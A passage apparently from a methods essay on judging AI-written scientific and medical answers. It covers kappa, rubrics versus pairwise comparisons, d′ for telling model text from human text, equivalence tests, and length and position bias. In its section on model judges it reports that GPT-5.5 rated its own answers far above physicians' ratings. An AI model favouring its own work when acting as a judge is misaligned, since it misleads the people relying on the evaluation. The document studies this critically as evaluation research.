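The scores for correctness are less certain than the raw agreement suggests. A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, and the two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were rated correct, so the two would often agree by chance. If each scientist marked 89% of them correct at random, they would agree 0.89² + 0.11² = 80.4% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (85.8 − 80.4)/(100 − 80.4) = 0.28, the value the study reports.

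The same figures suggest that when one scientist marked a criticism as incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. They disagreed on 14.2% of criticisms, so each marked about 7.1% as incorrect that the other accepted. If each marked 11% as incorrect in total, they agreed that only 3.9% were incorrect, about a third of 11%. The best human's lead of 6 to 10 points in correctness depends on these uncertain cases.

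### Preferences against rubrics

Researchers disagree about whether judges should compare answers or score them against a rubric. Hwang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on the limits of preferences. They took a benchmark in which a model scores research reports for relevance, coverage and citations, and compared its scores with experts' preferences. The scores matched the preferences better for the ranking of whole systems (a correlation of 0.40) than for individual reports (0.25).

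The model judge and the experts agreed poorly on separate qualities. In a smaller test of 60 pairs of reports, the judge's coverage scores matched the experts' preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, counting ties as a third possible verdict. The match rose to 58.3% when the experts rated coverage itself. However, experts needed about 90 minutes to rate and rank three reports, roughly twice as long as for ranking alone.

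Experts also weighted the qualities differently, so two panels could agree on every rating and still prefer different answers. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings for relevance and coverage, while another cared much more about whether citations supported the claims.

Feng and colleagues disagree, writing that rubrics are "substantially less accurate than conducting head-to-head comparisons", particularly in fields that need a lot of expertise. Their evidence is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. The instructions for each level differed only in whether they called for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, such as precision and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers then compared pairs of answers on some tasks and scored answers against expert-written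 rubrics on others.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdicts that favoured the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per verdict | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap in the second row looks much larger than the gap in the first because the second row combines many verdicts. Lawyers made about 17 comparisons of each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority verdict is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

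"Accurate" here means matching the order that the instructions were meant to produce. No one established that the "excellent" answers contained better law. They were also almost always longer, so choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. In 300 comparisons by returning lawyers, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

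To separate the effect of length from everything else, they assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the advantage from length and Q is the advantage from everything else, the win rate is 50 + Q + L before the reversal and 50 + Q − L after it. This gives L = (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage, and with equal lengths the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time. That is much closer to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the reversal test covered only comparisons, so we can't tell how much length affected the rubric scores. As with any adjustment for length, L may also include the benefit of useful extra analysis.

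*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, raises two more objections. The instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers usually differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect such differences. No one had checked the rubrics against answers that had already been graded, either. A poor result for these rubrics doesn't show that rubrics in general are worse.

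The quality of a rubric makes a large difference. In *RubricBench* (2026), model judges did worse with rubrics they wrote themselves than with rubrics written by people, and more computing time did not close the gap.

Feng and colleagues also discuss a study by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion about OpenEvidence. Its twelve physicians scored each answer separately on a four-point scale, and general-purpose models did better than the specialised tools. The scoring method may not explain the disagreement, because the questions also came from a different source and the physicians from a single institution. OpenEvidence also collected the data for Feng and colleagues' study and paid the physicians who took part. To find out whether the method matters, researchers would have to give the same answers to similar judges and change only how the judges give their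 verdicts.

The two methods can be combined. In *ResearchQA*, model judges agreed better with experts' preferences when they had a rubric while comparing answers. *SoK* cites similar evidence from US law exams, where a model judge that used the rubric to compare answers did as well as one that scored each answer separately. Judges could also compare each answer with a reference answer and explain their verdict on every criterion, but according to *SoK*, this is still untested.

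## Testing whether judges can tell which answer is the model's

To learn whether judges can tell which answers came from the model, evaluators have to ask them, because preferences and ratings don't show it. In some studies the judges' guesses are only a check on the blinding, and in others, as in Turing's game, they are the main result. A figure such as "72% identified" is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluators set up the test and how often judges mistook a human's answer for the model's.

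### One answer or two, fixed text or live questioning

In a single-answer test, the judge reads one answer and says whether a model or a person wrote it. In a paired test, the judge reads one answer of each kind and picks the model's. The paired test is easier because the judge can compare the two answers and knows that exactly one is the model's. It also prevents a judge from calling nearly every answer human. A judge may still favour the left-hand answer, but evaluators can measure that habit separately.

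The wording of the question can affect how well judges do. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, had 3,824 people each judge one pair of answers to a question about a short story. Some had to find the AI's answer and the others the human's. The two tasks are logically the same, since finding one answer identifies the other. But when the AI was GPT-5, people looking for the AI's answer did clearly better than those looking for the human's.

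In most scientific studies the judge reads fixed text. In a live test, such as Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats, the judge can ask follow-up questions. A physicist who suspects that an answer is superficial could ask what happens if one assumption fails. A model that passes with fixed text might therefore fail under questioning.

It also matters whether the model is told to pass as human. Jones and Bergen told GPT-4 to imitate a person, and in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". Evaluators of scientific answers usually tell the model only to answer well, or briefly. Judges who recognise those answers might not recognise the model's answers if it were told to imitate a hurried expert.

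### Frequent users and amateurs in HC3

Guo and colleagues compared several of these formats in early 2023, using HC3, their collection of human and ChatGPT answers. Eight frequent ChatGPT users judged both pairs and single answers, while nine amateurs who had never heard of ChatGPT judged only single answers.

| Judges and format | ChatGPT's answers detected, English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users, pairs | 90% | 93% |
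| Frequent users, single answers | 81% | 86% |
| Amateurs, single answers | 48% | 54% |

Experience with ChatGPT made a large difference, and having a pair of answers to compare made a smaller one. Such amateurs would be hard to recruit today, so the bottom row is mainly of historical interest.

For single answers, the table shows the share of ChatGPT's answers that judges detected, but not how often they wrongly attributed a human answer to ChatGPT, which Guo and colleagues don't report. If the amateurs made that mistake 48% of the time, they were guessing, but if they made it only 10% of the time, they could tell the sources apart quite well and were reluctant to say "ChatGPT".

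### Separating sensitivity from bias

*Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, the 2025 study of radiotherapy questions, gives both figures. Physicians in European radiotherapy departments wrote down questions that came up in their daily work, and the researchers drew 50 at random. Three radiation oncologists, each with at least ten years' experience, answered all 50. They could look things up but not use generative AI. The researchers also put the questions to a medical version of Llama 3 small enough for a hospital to run on its own computer, and asked it for "very brief" answers.

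The physician who had submitted a question then saw its four answers in random order. The physician rated the quality of each answer, marked whether it could be harmful in a clinical decision, and said whether a human or an AI had written it. Physicians correctly identified the source of 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the experts'.

That makes 153 correct verdicts out of 200, or 76.5%. But a judge who said "human" every time would have scored 75%, because three quarters of the answers were human, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the judges could tell the answers apart. It is better to report two separate rates. The *hit rate* H is the share of the model's answers that judges attribute to the model (0.72), and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of human answers that they attribute to the model (1 − 0.78 = 0.22).

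Signal detection theory combines the two. Suppose every answer gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both sources. The experts' answers average 0 and the model's average d′. The judge says "model" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold t. Then

H = Φ(d′ − t) and F = Φ(−t)

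where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(H) = d′ − t and z(F) = −t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.72) − z(0.22) = 0.583 + 0.772 ≈ 1.36

This is the judges' *sensitivity*. (Medical papers often use the same word for the hit rate alone.) Their *bias* is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages:

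c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = 0.09

The small positive value means the judges leaned slightly towards "human". The next table shows the results equally sensitive judges would have had with other thresholds.

| Judges' threshold | Model's answers called the model's | Experts' answers called the model's | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to say "model" | 91% | 50% | 1.36 |
| As in the study | 72% | 22% | 1.36 |
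| Slow to say "model" | 39% | 5% | 1.36 |

All three groups of judges separate the sources equally well, but a report that gave only the first column would make them look excellent, fair or hopeless. Judges' expectations about how many texts come from AI can move the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) used AI models as judges and told them in different runs that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. According to the theory, this should change the bias but not d′, so it can be used to check whether the theory fits.

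The theory also predicts how often a judge would identify the model's answer in a pair by picking the more machine-like one. The difference between the two impressions has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), which is 83% here. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 50 model answers. If the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for d′ is about 0.9 to 1.8, which corresponds to 74–90% accuracy on pairs. The physicians also saw all four answers together, so they could already make some comparisons.

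HC3 offers a rough test of the prediction. If frequent users made false alarms as often as they missed ChatGPT's answers (19% in English), their d′ was 1.76, which predicts 89% correct on pairs. They scored 90%. For Chinese, the prediction is 94% and the result was 93%. English explanations of computing terms, where the human text came from Wikipedia, did not fit the prediction, though there were only about 30 questions. Frequent users detected 61% of ChatGPT's answers shown singly but 97% in pairs, far above the predicted 65%. Judges may have needed both versions to see the difference, because Wikipedia's prose is also impersonal and tidy, or they may have been reluctant to label a single text "ChatGPT".

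### Details that change d′

Researchers calculate d′ from pairs in different ways. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues treated "the target is on the first screen" as the signal and took z(H) − z(F) without dividing by √2. People looking for GPT-4's answer had a d′ of 1.36, the same as the radiation oncologists, but here it means roughly 75% correct on pairs, not the 83% it would mean if they had divided by √2. Values of d′ from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies used the same formula.

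Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which asked people to identify AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI targets, and likewise 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of human targets. With this correction, a judge who labels ten model answers and ten human answers correctly has a hit rate of 10.5/11, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/11 and a d′ of 3.4. The researchers left "not sure" responses out of the calculation and reported them separately. This is reasonable, but a judge who answers only the easy cases will look more sensitive than one who always answers.

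The false-alarm rate matters in live tests too. In Jones and Bergen's test, judges rated GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and actual humans as human 67% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would have given both the same rate, so the 54% doesn't show that they were guessing. With H = 0.46 and F = 0.33, d′ is 0.34. The judges had some ability to spot GPT-4, though not much, and they leaned towards answering "human".

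### What gave the answers away

In the radiotherapy study, the most obvious cue was length. The model's answers had a median of 35.5 words and the experts' about 17, despite the instruction to be very brief. Physicians were less likely to recognise longer expert answers as human. The researchers report this effect as an odds ratio of −0.07, which is presumably a change in log-odds, since odds ratios can't be negative. They suspect that recognising the source influenced the quality ratings, which averaged 3.38 out of 5 for the model and 3.63 for the experts.

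Matching the length of the answers does not remove the other cues to their source. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, four Danish psychologists and a locally run Llama 3.1 model replied to the same five invented patient messages. The median reply was 1,674 characters for the model and 1,587 for the psychologists. Fifty-four clinicians correctly identified the source of 63% of the model's replies and 79% of the psychologists', which gives a d′ of 1.12, not far below that of the radiation oncologists. The researchers had predicted that clinicians would do no better than chance.

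Clinicians often gave uneven style and informality as reasons for thinking a person had written a reply. The researchers had the psychologists' Danish translated into English with its errors and idioms kept, which preserved these cues. They suggest that human replies were easier to identify because roughness is a clearer sign of a person than polish is of a machine. That may be right, but a tendency to answer "human" (c = 0.23) would by itself produce the same gap between 79% and 63%. The study also used only ten replies, so one or two unusual ones could have had a large effect.

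Judges may also use an answer's quality as a cue to its source. *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content*, by Silva, Khera and colleagues, describes a contest the journal *Stroke* held in 2024 for essays on disputed questions in stroke care. People wrote 22 of the essays and models wrote 12. According to Scalene's *Stroke contest / PRW / LLMs and Peer Review* (2024), the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA-2, all long outdated. The 38 reviewers, members of the journal's editorial board, identified the type of author correctly 50% of the time, while answering "human" every time would have been correct about 65% of the time.

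Reviewers were more likely to attribute an essay to AI if they found it persuasive (odds ratio 1.53). But the clinicians who judged advice-column replies in Franke Föyen and colleagues' study attributed their preferred replies to human experts. So we can't assume judges will always attribute the answer they think is better to a person, or always to a machine.

Reviewers did much better in an experiment at a 2023 conference on decision-making research, reported in *Evaluating science* (Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues, 2024). The 217 participating scientists each agreed to review four abstracts, knowing that AI had written one of them. They rated how likely each abstract was to be AI-generated, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.69 for ChatGPT's abstracts and 2.73 for the others. The regression gives a larger gap, 4.15 points, for human reviewers alone, so these averages appear to include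 ratings by GPT-4, which could not tell the two kinds apart.

Dividing the gap between the average ratings by the typical standard deviation gives a sensitivity of (6.69 − 2.73)/2.58 = 1.53, or about 86% correct when judging pairs. But ChatGPT had received only the name of a research area and had invented the studies it described. Reviewers also rated the quality of this research far lower, at 4.01 against 6.88. They may have noticed weak or implausible research, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could recognise a model's account of a real study.

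*Confidence without consensus?* avoids this problem. Three 2026 models each wrote abstracts for the same 15 published urology papers, working from the text of each paper, so their abstracts described the same research as the originals. Eight urologists then judged all four versions. They called 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts AI-written, 51% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

### Below chance is not indistinguishable

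The urologists called 40% of Claude's abstracts AI-written, but they also called 38% of the human abstracts AI-written. With false alarms almost as frequent as correct identifications, d′ is only 0.06. The 40% is below the 50% expected from guessing because the urologists leaned towards answering "human", not because Claude's imitation was especially convincing.

Accuracy can also be low for a quite different reason. Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, gave seven doctors 21 abstracts, 11 by ChatGPT and 10 from leading journals. Six of the doctors were orthopaedic specialists or trainees. They called 17 of 66 ChatGPT abstracts AI-written (26%), but made the same judgment about 35 of 60 human ones (58%). This gives

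d′ = z(0.258) − z(0.583) = −0.651 − 0.210 = −0.86

A negative d′ means that the judges found the human abstracts more machine-like than the machine's. The six doctors were right in 42 of 126 verdicts, so reversing every verdict would have made them right in 84 (67%). Guessing would produce a score as low as 42 only about once in 10,000 tries, although this overstates the evidence because all six read the same 21 abstracts. The doctors could therefore tell the two sources apart to some extent, but they tended to mistake one for the other.

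ChatGPT's abstracts can deceive reviewers, as Makiev and colleagues conclude, but that doesn't mean the abstracts were like human ones. If they had been, nobody could have sorted them, either correctly or with the labels reversed. The seventh doctor, who was not an orthopaedist but was interested in statistics, got 16 of 21 right by treating mistakes in the presentation of statistics as a sign of a human author. The professors relied mainly on the general context and the applicability of the conclusion as signs of a human author.

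| Judges and source | Model's texts called AI | Human texts called AI | d′ | Predicted accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncologists, medical Llama 3 | 72% | 22% | 1.36 | 83% |
| Clinicians, Llama 3.1 | 63% | 21% | 1.12 | 79% |
| Urologists, GPT-5.5 | 57% | 38% | 0.49 | 63% |
| Live judges, GPT-4 | 46% | 33% | 0.34 | 59% |
| Urologists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 38% | 0.06 | 52% |
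| Orthopaedists, ChatGPT | 26% | 58% | −0.86 | 27% |

Agreement between judges helps to distinguish the last two rows. Judges who share a misleading cue tend to pick the same texts, so they should agree more often than judges who are guessing. The urologists agreed no more often than expected by chance (a kappa of −0.009), which fits guessing.

AI judges can reverse the labels too. When Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the AI's answer in a pair, its d′ was 0.79, but when they asked it to find the human's, its d′ was −1.11. In both tasks it relied heavily on length and tended to pick the longer answer. The longer answer was usually GPT-4's own, so this tendency helped it find the AI's answer but led it to mistake the AI's answer for the human's.

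Even a d′ of zero would show only that the judges who took the test could not tell the answers apart. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, while people looking for the human answer had a d′ of 0.27. People still used length as a clue, which had worked well with GPT-4 but no longer did with GPT-5. As a judge, GPT-5 had a d′ of about 2 in both tasks. *Scientific Writing in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that the detection program GPTZero correctly classified all 12 AI essays from the *Stroke* contest and 95.5% of the human ones. The editorial board had classified 50% of the same essays correctly.

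### "No significant difference" does not show equivalence

A researcher who finds that judges were right 50% of the time may report that accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. With few judgments, this is almost guaranteed. After 30 judgments, the 95% interval around 50% runs from 32% to 68% (1.96 × √(0.25/30) = 0.18 on either side). Judges who could identify the model two times out of three might easily produce this result.

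To claim that judges can't tell the sources apart, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, for example 5 percentage points, within which accuracy would count as close enough to chance. They then calculate a 90% interval for accuracy, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%. (Using a 90% interval keeps the risk of a false claim at 5%, because accuracy can lie outside the margin on only one side at a time.)

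The number of judgments required follows from the standard error, s = 0.5/√n. The 90% interval extends 1.645s on either side of the observed accuracy, so the observed accuracy must be within 0.05 − 1.645s of 50%. If judges are really guessing, it will be within 1.282s of 50% in 80% of studies. For an 80% chance of success, we therefore need

0.05 − 1.645s = 1.282s

which gives s = 0.0171 and n ≈ 860.

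| Margin around 50% | Independent judgments needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 860 |
| 10 points | about 215 |
| 15 points | about 95 |

These totals assume independent judgments and rise if several judges see the same question. Few studies come close to them. In *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, eight spine specialists made 240 judgments and were right 125 times, or 52%. The 90% interval runs from 47% to 57%, so even this near-chance result fails a test with a 5-point margin, though it would pass with a 10-point margin. The urologists' result for Claude is also less conclusive than it looks, since the 95% interval for d′ is about −0.26 to 0.39, and the upper end corresponds to 61% accuracy on pairs.

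Accuracy alone can also mislead, because a bored judge who says "human" every time, or always picks the answer on the left, will score 50% on a balanced set however different the answers are. A large enough panel of such judges would pass the equivalence test. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting judges' bias toward one label or position, and by mixing in answers that an attentive judge should recognise as a model's, such as unedited ones from an old model. If judges miss those too, their failure on the rest is little evidence that the answers are hard to tell apart.

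The same reasoning applies to ratings. In the radiotherapy study, physicians marked 16% of the model's answers and 13% of the experts' as potentially harmful (P = 0.63), and the study concluded that the model answered "similarly well". But the 95% interval for this difference of 3 percentage points runs from about 8 points in the model's favour to 15 points against it. The data are therefore compatible with a model that gives potentially harmful answers twice as often as the experts. The results for individual questions also point slightly against the model, which did worse than all three experts on nine questions and better than all three on two.

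*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025), a chemistry paper, makes the mistake more openly. Malikussaid and Nuha trained Mistral's Magistral Small model further on chemical data. Evaluators then rated the model's answers and those of human experts without knowing the source.

| Quality | Model | Experts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.042 |
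| Synthetic feasibility | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.038 |
| Chemical creativity | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.576 |
| Reasoning quality | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.421 |
| Overall usefulness | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.045 |

Malikussaid and Nuha call the model "statistically indistinguishable" from the experts in creativity and reasoning because p > 0.4, and say that it is on par with them for all practical purposes. They did not set a margin for how large a difference would still count as on par. The 0.1-point difference in creativity has a p-value of 0.576, which implies a standard error of about 0.18 and a 95% interval for the experts' lead of −0.25 to 0.45 points. That interval includes 0.4, the experts' lead in accuracy, which Malikussaid and Nuha accept as a real difference. For reasoning, the same calculation gives −0.14 to 0.34. With a margin of 0.2 points, neither quality would pass an equivalence test.

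This was not a source-identification test either. Several evaluators remarked that they often couldn't tell who had written a good answer, but nobody counted how often they were right. The best evidence on whether they could tell the answers apart comes from the preference test, in which they chose the experts' answers 57% of the time (p = 0.021). Judges can't consistently prefer one source's answers over another's unless they can see some difference between them. So the evaluators distinguished the model's answers from the experts' to some extent, whether or not they could have said which was which.

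## Choosing the judges: specialists, lay people or models

Judges can see a clear difference between two answers and still miss an error in one of them. For example, an answer about the age of a lava flow might contain one of these made-up errors.

| Error in the answer | What a judge needs to catch it |
|---|---|
| The flow is 2 million years old, and the layer beneath it is 1 million years old | Careful reading and the idea that lower layers are normally older |
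| Radiocarbon dating gave the age of 2 million years | Knowing that radiocarbon works only up to about 50,000 years |
| Argon trapped in the lava before it erupted makes the rock look too young | Experience with argon dating, in which trapped argon makes rocks look too old |
| A 2019 survey dated the flow to 2 million years, when the survey actually gives 1.2 million | The survey |

Many lay readers could catch the first error, and most geologists would catch the second. A geologist who doesn't date rocks would probably miss the third, and nobody can catch the fourth without opening the survey. A judge who lacks the relevant knowledge can assess only the writing, and a false sentence can be as well written as a true one. In CLINB, the most popular answer about the CESM1 climate model named the wrong atmospheric component, although many of the judges were climate researchers.

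### Lay judges

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants evaluated answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and others by a language model. Physicians had labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors', and the low-accuracy ones about the same. Many were also inclined to follow the low-accuracy advice, even when it was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary care.

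An inaccurate model could therefore do as well as doctors in a preference test with these participants. Only the accurate answers scored clearly above the doctors', so the participants had some sensitivity to accuracy, but they may have been responding to something that accompanied it, such as completeness.

Lay people are still the right judges of some qualities. A patient can say whether an explanation was clear, while a specialist who already understood the subject may not notice that it was unclear. Evaluators can have specialists rate accuracy and lay readers rate clarity, and report the two ratings separately.

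### Matching specialists to questions

A specialist in one field may be little better than a lay person at judging answers in another, so judges need questions from their own field. In June 2026, Feng and colleagues gave each of 149 physicians questions from their own specialty. Together, the physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions in 30 specialties.

The study compared AI systems only with one another, so it can't show how any of them compares with a doctor. OpenEvidence, which makes the winning system, ran the surveys and supplied the questions from its own platform, and 52.3% of the physicians had accounts with it. The system still came first among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin. It also came first on a separate set of health questions, where its lead on accuracy was 14.1 points instead of 24.7.

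The study is more useful as evidence about judges. Physicians favoured longer answers despite knowing the subject. The effect of length went beyond Claude's accuracy ratings, as every system, even last-placed GPT-5.5, won more comparisons than it lost on both accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one. Length had the least effect on ratings of source quality.

Every physician was matched, so the study can't show how much matching helped. Evaluators could find out by also giving some questions to physicians from other specialties and comparing how many known errors each group catches. Narrow matching may leave only a few suitable judges for a question, and they may know one another's work well enough to recognise it. An easier alternative is to let judges mark the questions they don't feel qualified to judge.

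### Measuring agreement

If two qualified judges often disagree about the same answers, one judge's verdict is weak evidence. But raw agreement can be high mostly by chance, as it was in the ratings of peer-review criticisms, so evaluators also need kappa. Suppose two panels of two judges each compare 100 pairs of answers (the numbers are invented).

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges prefer the model | 40 | 80 |
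| Both judges prefer the expert | 40 | 0 |
| The judges disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Each judge prefers the model half the time in panel 1 and 90% of the time in panel 2, which raises the agreement expected by chance from 50% to 82%. Kappa is therefore 0.60 for panel 1 but slightly negative for panel 2, where the judges never both preferred the expert.

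Kappa can be low even when the judges are good. If the model's answer is better in nearly every pair, the judges have few chances to show that they can recognise the exceptions. Evaluators should therefore report raw agreement and kappa together, and include some pairs in which the expert's answer is likely to win.

When judges use an ordered scale, a *weighted kappa* penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The quadratic version divides the average squared distance between the judges' verdicts by the average expected by chance, then subtracts the result from one. On a five-point scale, "A much better" and "A slightly better" are one step apart, so their squared distance is 1, while "A much better" and "B much better" are four steps apart, so theirs is 16.

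Feng and colleagues report both raw agreement between physicians, which was between 74.1% and 76.9% on all five qualities, and weighted kappa, which was 0.09 for how easily an answer could be checked and between 0.23 and 0.38 for the other four. The physicians' agreement on ease of checking was therefore barely better than chance, which raw agreement alone would not have shown. Feng and colleagues call the other four kappa values "moderate to high", which is generous for figures closer to 0 than to 1. With agreement this low, a single physician's verdict provides little information, though the average of many can still be informative.

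### Models as judges

A model can judge thousands of pairs of answers in the time a specialist needs for a few. To test how well models can stand in for physicians, Feng and colleagues gave three models the same comparisons as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others differently.

Kendall's tau measures this as the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four systems form six pairs, so there are 30 pairs across the five qualities. The last column below is calculated from tau, assuming no systems tied.

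| Judge | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Several models as a jury | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

A judge that picked the right winner on every quality would get at least 15 of the 30 pairs right. GPT-5.5 and the jury each got fewer than 15, so each must have put the wrong system first on at least one quality. GPT-5.5 showed strong *self-preference*, rating its own answers far higher than the physicians did, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Combining models into a jury did not cancel this out. Some of the other disagreements matter less, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy.

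In July 2025, Zhao and colleagues compared model judges' choices with researchers' votes on SciArena, which had collected 13,204 votes. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time. Guessing would match about half the time, because researchers had chosen the left-hand and right-hand answers about equally often. Corrected for chance, o3's agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.3, though newer models may do better.

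A judge this inaccurate can still be useful if its errors are random, meaning that it matches researchers 65.1% of the time no matter which answer they prefer. If researchers prefer system A in 70% of comparisons, the judge will choose A in 0.651 × 70% + 0.349 × 30% = 56%. A's lead is smaller, but enough comparisons will still reveal it. If the judge's errors instead lean in one direction, for example because it always favours longer answers, more comparisons will make the result look more precise without correcting the bias.

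In Feng and colleagues' study, the model judges found larger differences between systems than the physicians did. Consistency may explain part of this, because one model judges every pair in the same way, while the differing tastes of 149 physicians partly cancel out. This is a reason to distrust a model judge's wide margins. Model and human judges can also disagree widely when people wrote some of the answers. In CLINB, the AI judge rated GPT-5 highest of the five leading systems, and the Experts rated it lowest.

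Models can also be too lenient when they judge one text at a time. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, which covers 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, human reviewers rejected 73% of the manuscripts, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%. Each model could therefore have agreed with the humans about whether to reject on at most 29% of the manuscripts. Such a judge might still rank two manuscripts correctly, but its verdict that a manuscript is acceptable is almost no evidence of the manuscript's quality.

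### Giving the judge the guidelines

One remedy for missing knowledge is to give the judge a reference text. *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* (Széll, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 34 questions about anaesthesia in orthopaedic surgery. Three anaesthesiologists, each with 10 to 20 years' experience, and three OpenAI models answered every question under the same length limits. GPT-5.2 then compared each model's answer with each expert's. For most questions it had extracts from clinical guidelines or a review article, and it was instructed to prefer the more correct, safe and practical answer.

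| Model | Preferred to experts, without guidelines | Preferred to experts, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.1% | 97.1% |

In the right-hand column, the models wrote their answers using the same guideline extracts as the judge, while the experts had no access to guidelines. GPT-4o's improvement therefore shows that it could use the text it would be marked against. That is a useful skill, but having the text gave it an advantage over the experts. GPT-5.2 also judged its own answers, and the study has no second judge to show how much self-preference contributed to the 95.1%.

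A judge that prefers a model as old as GPT-3.5-turbo to experienced specialists two times out of three may be rewarding something other than good medicine. The doctors in the Hannover study almost always preferred physicians' answers to GPT-3.5's, though the questions were different and the doctors could tell which answers were which. Two anaesthesia reviewers examined the answers to five of the questions and found that clinicians were concise and often left out details from the guidelines, while the models were more comprehensive and structured. A judge checking answers against a guideline will notice such omissions, even if a colleague would have taken the details for granted.

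Széll and colleagues also checked GPT-5.2 for position bias, using a test that any evaluator could copy. They had it compare two answers that the same model had given to the same question. Neither answer had any systematic advantage, so GPT-5.2 should have chosen each position equally often. In 510 comparisons, it called 241 ties, chose the answer in position B 179 times and chose the one in position A 90 times.

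The judge saw each pair of model and expert answers in only one order, which the researchers chose at random. Any *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, was therefore about as likely to help the model's answer as the expert's. The bias would tend to pull the win rates towards 50%, so it can't explain why they were so high.

### The Harvard peer-review study

The most lopsided result from a model judge comes from a study of peer review that King and Worthington published in October 2026. Reviews of manuscripts are not answers to scientific questions, but the study is useful here because it includes several checks on its judge. It used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The service asks reviewers to be comprehensive and to write at least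 one and a half to two pages. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high in quality.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper. For the "matched" review, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no other tools. For the "tuned" review, it had a prompt written for the purpose and searched the web about 12 times per review.

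*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as the judge. GPT-5.5 comes from a different company than the model that wrote the AI reviews, so it wasn't judging its own writing. For each paper, it first decided which of seven areas applied, such as methods, framing, and figures and tables. It then chose the better review overall and in each of those areas, and scored both reviews from 0 to 10. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

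This rule deals with position bias. A judge that always picked the first review would never produce a win, and one that chose at random would produce a consistent verdict only half the time. GPT-5.5 chose the tuned AI review in both orders for 132 of the 134 pairs, and its choice changed with the order in the other two. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* points out that one of the paper's figures appears to show 134 out of 134, but the difference has no practical effect.

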